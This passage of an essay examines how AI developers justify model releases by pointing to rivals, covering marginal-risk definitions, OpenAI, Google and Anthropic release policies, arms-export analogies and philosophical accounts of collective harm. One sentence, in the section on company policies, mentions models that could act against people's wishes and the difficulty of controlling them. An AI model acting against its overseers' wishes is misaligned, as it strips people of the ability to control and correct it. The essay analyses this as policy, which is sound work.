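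An opponent who adapts can make a successful system less effective, as Islamic State fighters did in Mosul by tunnelling between houses. Tumours don't change to escape software, and other drivers have little reason to seek out collisions with a Waymo. Past results should therefore be a better guide to future performance for driverless cars and breast-scan AI, if the software, places and patients stay similar. Some people may learn to cut in front of a cautious car, but that is more like the risk-taking of Peltzman's drivers than an enemy's attempt to defeat a system.

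The weapons record is a better guide to what happens after a civilian system proves safe than to whether it is safer per use, which trials and crash data measure directly. Governments with accurate bombs approved targets in riskier places and judged the new strikes against a baseline of cruder bombs. A city could similarly cut its bus service because robotaxis are safe, or a health service could close its therapy clinics because patients using a chatbot did better than patients on a waiting list. The crash statistics or the trial would still be correct, but the comparison would not have included the people who lost the bus or the therapist.

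## Comparing a model's release with what rivals offer

A city can count its bus passengers before it replaces the buses with robotaxis. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has a harder baseline to work out, because it depends on what competitors will do. If a similar model is already available, the company can argue that holding back its own would protect nobody. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument:

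1. Other developers offer the same capability, or soon will.
2. An act does only as much harm as the difference it makes.
3. So releasing the model does little or no harm.

Arms exporters have long defended their sales in the same way, saying that if they do not sell, others will.

### Marginal risk

In AI policy, the usual term for the difference a release makes is marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applied it to general-purpose models whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. The paper defined the model's marginal risk as how much it increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, or from older technology such as web search.

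*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that an open model adds. For fraudulent emails, for example, an analyst specifies the threat, estimates how much fraud happens without open models, and checks what spam filters and banks already stop. She then estimates how much fraud the open model would add, judges how hard that added fraud would be to defend against, and states her assumptions and uncertainties.

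Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of marginal risk for several of the seven kinds of misuse they examined. They thought the marginal risk was low for software that searches for security flaws, but expected such assessments to change as models and defences improved. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

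*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a different baseline, defining marginal risk as the risk language models add to what would exist if nobody used them. Suppose an attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year before language models, existing models raised it to 3 per cent, and a new one would raise it to 3.1 per cent. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points if the baseline includes existing models, and 2.1 points if it excludes them.

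*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for choosing inconsistent baselines and letting them shift, which could allow total risk to climb unnoticed. If developers accepted any release that added no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk, ten such releases could raise it by 63 per cent. The paper also compares marginal risk with a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But a new AI model usually adds to the models already in circulation, whereas a new signalling system usually replaces the old one.

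A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. Users may retrain an open model for harmful purposes, and better reasoning makes a model with weak safeguards more useful for those purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends setting triggers for further evaluation. It still treats marginal risk as a useful measure, and reserves the strictest testing, outside audits and monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

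### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all take rivals into account in the policies they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that the rival would already have raised the baseline risk and limited how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

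Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using the framework when it assessed Astra in September.

Google considers rivals' safeguards when it decides whether a model that people could misuse, for example to build weapons, is safe to release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also argues that some protections help society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the things it considers before releasing a model that could speed up AI research, where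 the danger includes the model acting against people's wishes. That is sensible, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make Google's any easier to control.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. The first version of its policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the measures Anthropic expects to take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet.

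Anthropic accepts extra duties when it believes the industry's models pose a high risk and it justifies going ahead by marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add to that from others. It must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how that affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal risk is small.

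OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's gives the public a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on the rival. If the rival became more careless, OpenAI could relax its safeguards again, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis has a different weakness because it compares the company's systems with the risks "unavoidably posed" by others, when the main question is often whether those risks can be avoided.

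### Would rivals do it anyway?

Restraint in arms exports has sometimes spread to other sellers and sometimes not. For years the United States refused most requests for armed drones, partly because of a 1987 agreement among governments to limit the spread of missile technology. China, which had not joined the agreement, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. The Trump administration loosened the American rules in 2020, partly in response to those sales. The case supports the replaceability argument less strongly than it seems to, because Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale within a few years of buying them. A rival's product may be a poor substitute, so a refusal can prevent some harm even if the buyer goes elsewhere.

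Restraint did spread with anti-personnel landmines. The United States suspended exports in 1992, other countries followed, and 122 governments signed a treaty banning the mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but Russia and China announced limits on their exports. Mines were cheap and brought in little money, so ending the trade cost exporters much less than stopping sales of an advanced AI model would cost a developer. In 2025, as the threat from Russia grew, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border it, decided to leave the treaty.

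The evidence from AI companies is mixed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company's practices spread to others through competition for staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has an obvious stake in this account, but safety policies like Anthropic's have spread across the industry, and GovAI notes that they became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

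Restraint is less likely to spread when it puts a company at a disadvantage. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training work in August 2026 after a security breach and put its largest training run on hold, but this short pause is weak evidence of whether rivals would join a longer one.

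A developer that treats its rivals' plans as fixed may badly underestimate the harm it does. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would lead to 60 deaths, and that further releases of similar models would add none. The developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will release a similar model. If the developer holds back, it expects 54 deaths, so its own release seems to add only six. But if holding back would lower the chance of the rival's release to 60 per cent, the developer should expect 36 deaths without its own release, which would therefore add 24.

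Companies could influence their rivals' choices by promising restraint if others show it too. Anthropic has made a limited promise of this kind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own models if necessary. But if every company made that promise and none could check the others' precautions, they might all wait for evidence that never came. Outside inspectors could help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for shared safety standards, which would also give each developer a better idea of what its rivals will do.

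### When nobody's release makes a difference

Even if rivals' plans are fixed, the replaceability argument depends on equating harm with the difference one act makes. This is the counterfactual account of harm, which many philosophers reject because of preemption cases such as Batman's heart attack. It also gives strange results for groups. If three developers all release models like the one above and 60 people die, each developer can truthfully say that the deaths would have happened without its release. The three differences add up to zero, even though the developers together caused 60 deaths.

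The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger, even though his effect on any one person is too small to feel. The same reasoning applies to a series of models that each make an attack very slightly easier.

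Each of Glover's bandits contributed to the harm, even if only by taking a bean. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered people whose individual acts make no difference, such as two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment when either bullet alone would have killed him. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act by itself harms nobody. On this view, an arms exporter can't excuse a sale to a brutal government just by pointing out that another seller was willing to make it.

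The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the harm. A developer's share is the harm its release adds, averaged over every possible order in which the developers could release their models. Whoever releases first adds 60 deaths and the others add none. Each developer goes first in a third of the orders, so its share is 20 deaths.

That share might be a fair basis for blame or for dividing the cost of compensation. It is a poor guide to whether a third developer should release its model when its rivals have already published their weights, because withholding the model would then save nobody. The developer could still owe a share of the compensation if it released.

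### A few months earlier

The replaceability argument is usually about whether a capability will become available, but the timing matters too. If a leading developer published the weights of its best model, attackers could have its hacking abilities months before a rival released anything similar, even if they would eventually get such abilities anyway.

As an invented example, suppose that attackers with a model's weights would do $20 million of damage a month until defenders had fixed the flaws it can find. Defenders are already using the closed version, and need 12 months to finish. If the developer publishes the weights now, the damage comes to $240 million. If it doesn't, a rival publishes a similar model in six months, attackers have only the remaining six months, and the damage is $120 million. The developer's release therefore adds $120 million, although the rival's model was certain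 to arrive. In general, the added harm is

$$\Delta H = h \times \min(g, T)$$

where *h* is the damage per month, *g* is the number of months until a rival releases a similar model, and *T* is the number of months defenders need.

The relevant gap is how far the rival lags in the dangerous ability. If the rival were six months behind in hacking but only three months behind on average, using the average would put the added harm at $60 million, half the true figure.

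The result depends on defenders using the time to fix flaws. If they started only after attacks began, the damage would be $240 million whoever released first, and waiting would just postpone it. The formula also leaves out any effect on the rival. Other developers can study published weights and build on them, so an early release may also bring the next dangerous model forward. If four developers in turn each advanced the schedule by three months, it would move up by a year in total.

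The benefits of earlier access are limited in the same way. The early release gives a researcher who can't afford a closed model six extra months of use, so her use of such models after that doesn't count as a benefit of the release.

### The case for staying in the race

The best defence of the rival baseline is that if one developer holds back, a worse one may take its place. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought the obvious calculation, which favours accepting, ignored the importance of a person's own commitments. But someone who cares mainly about the weapons' victims could reasonably want George to take the job.

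Amodei similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also thinks building it too fast is reckless, and wants companies to slow down without stopping. The argument for building is strongest for a developer that is clearly more careful than whoever would replace it, and whose withdrawal wouldn't lead anyone else to slow down. If the replacement would be just as careful, or if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, continuing to build could increase the risk.

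The case for George taking the job also depends on his working less zealously than the other man would. If he had to match the other man's output to keep the job, the weapons would be developed just as quickly. Similarly, a developer that joins the race because it is more careful weakens its justification each time it relaxes its safeguards to keep up. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival preserves some of the difference in caution, but a very small margin would satisfy it.

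Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would test the assumption that rivals will race regardless before relying on it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate a slowdown. He would have the work resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's plan could give up some of the American lead during the negotiations, but under Amodei's the United States could miss an agreement that China might have accepted.
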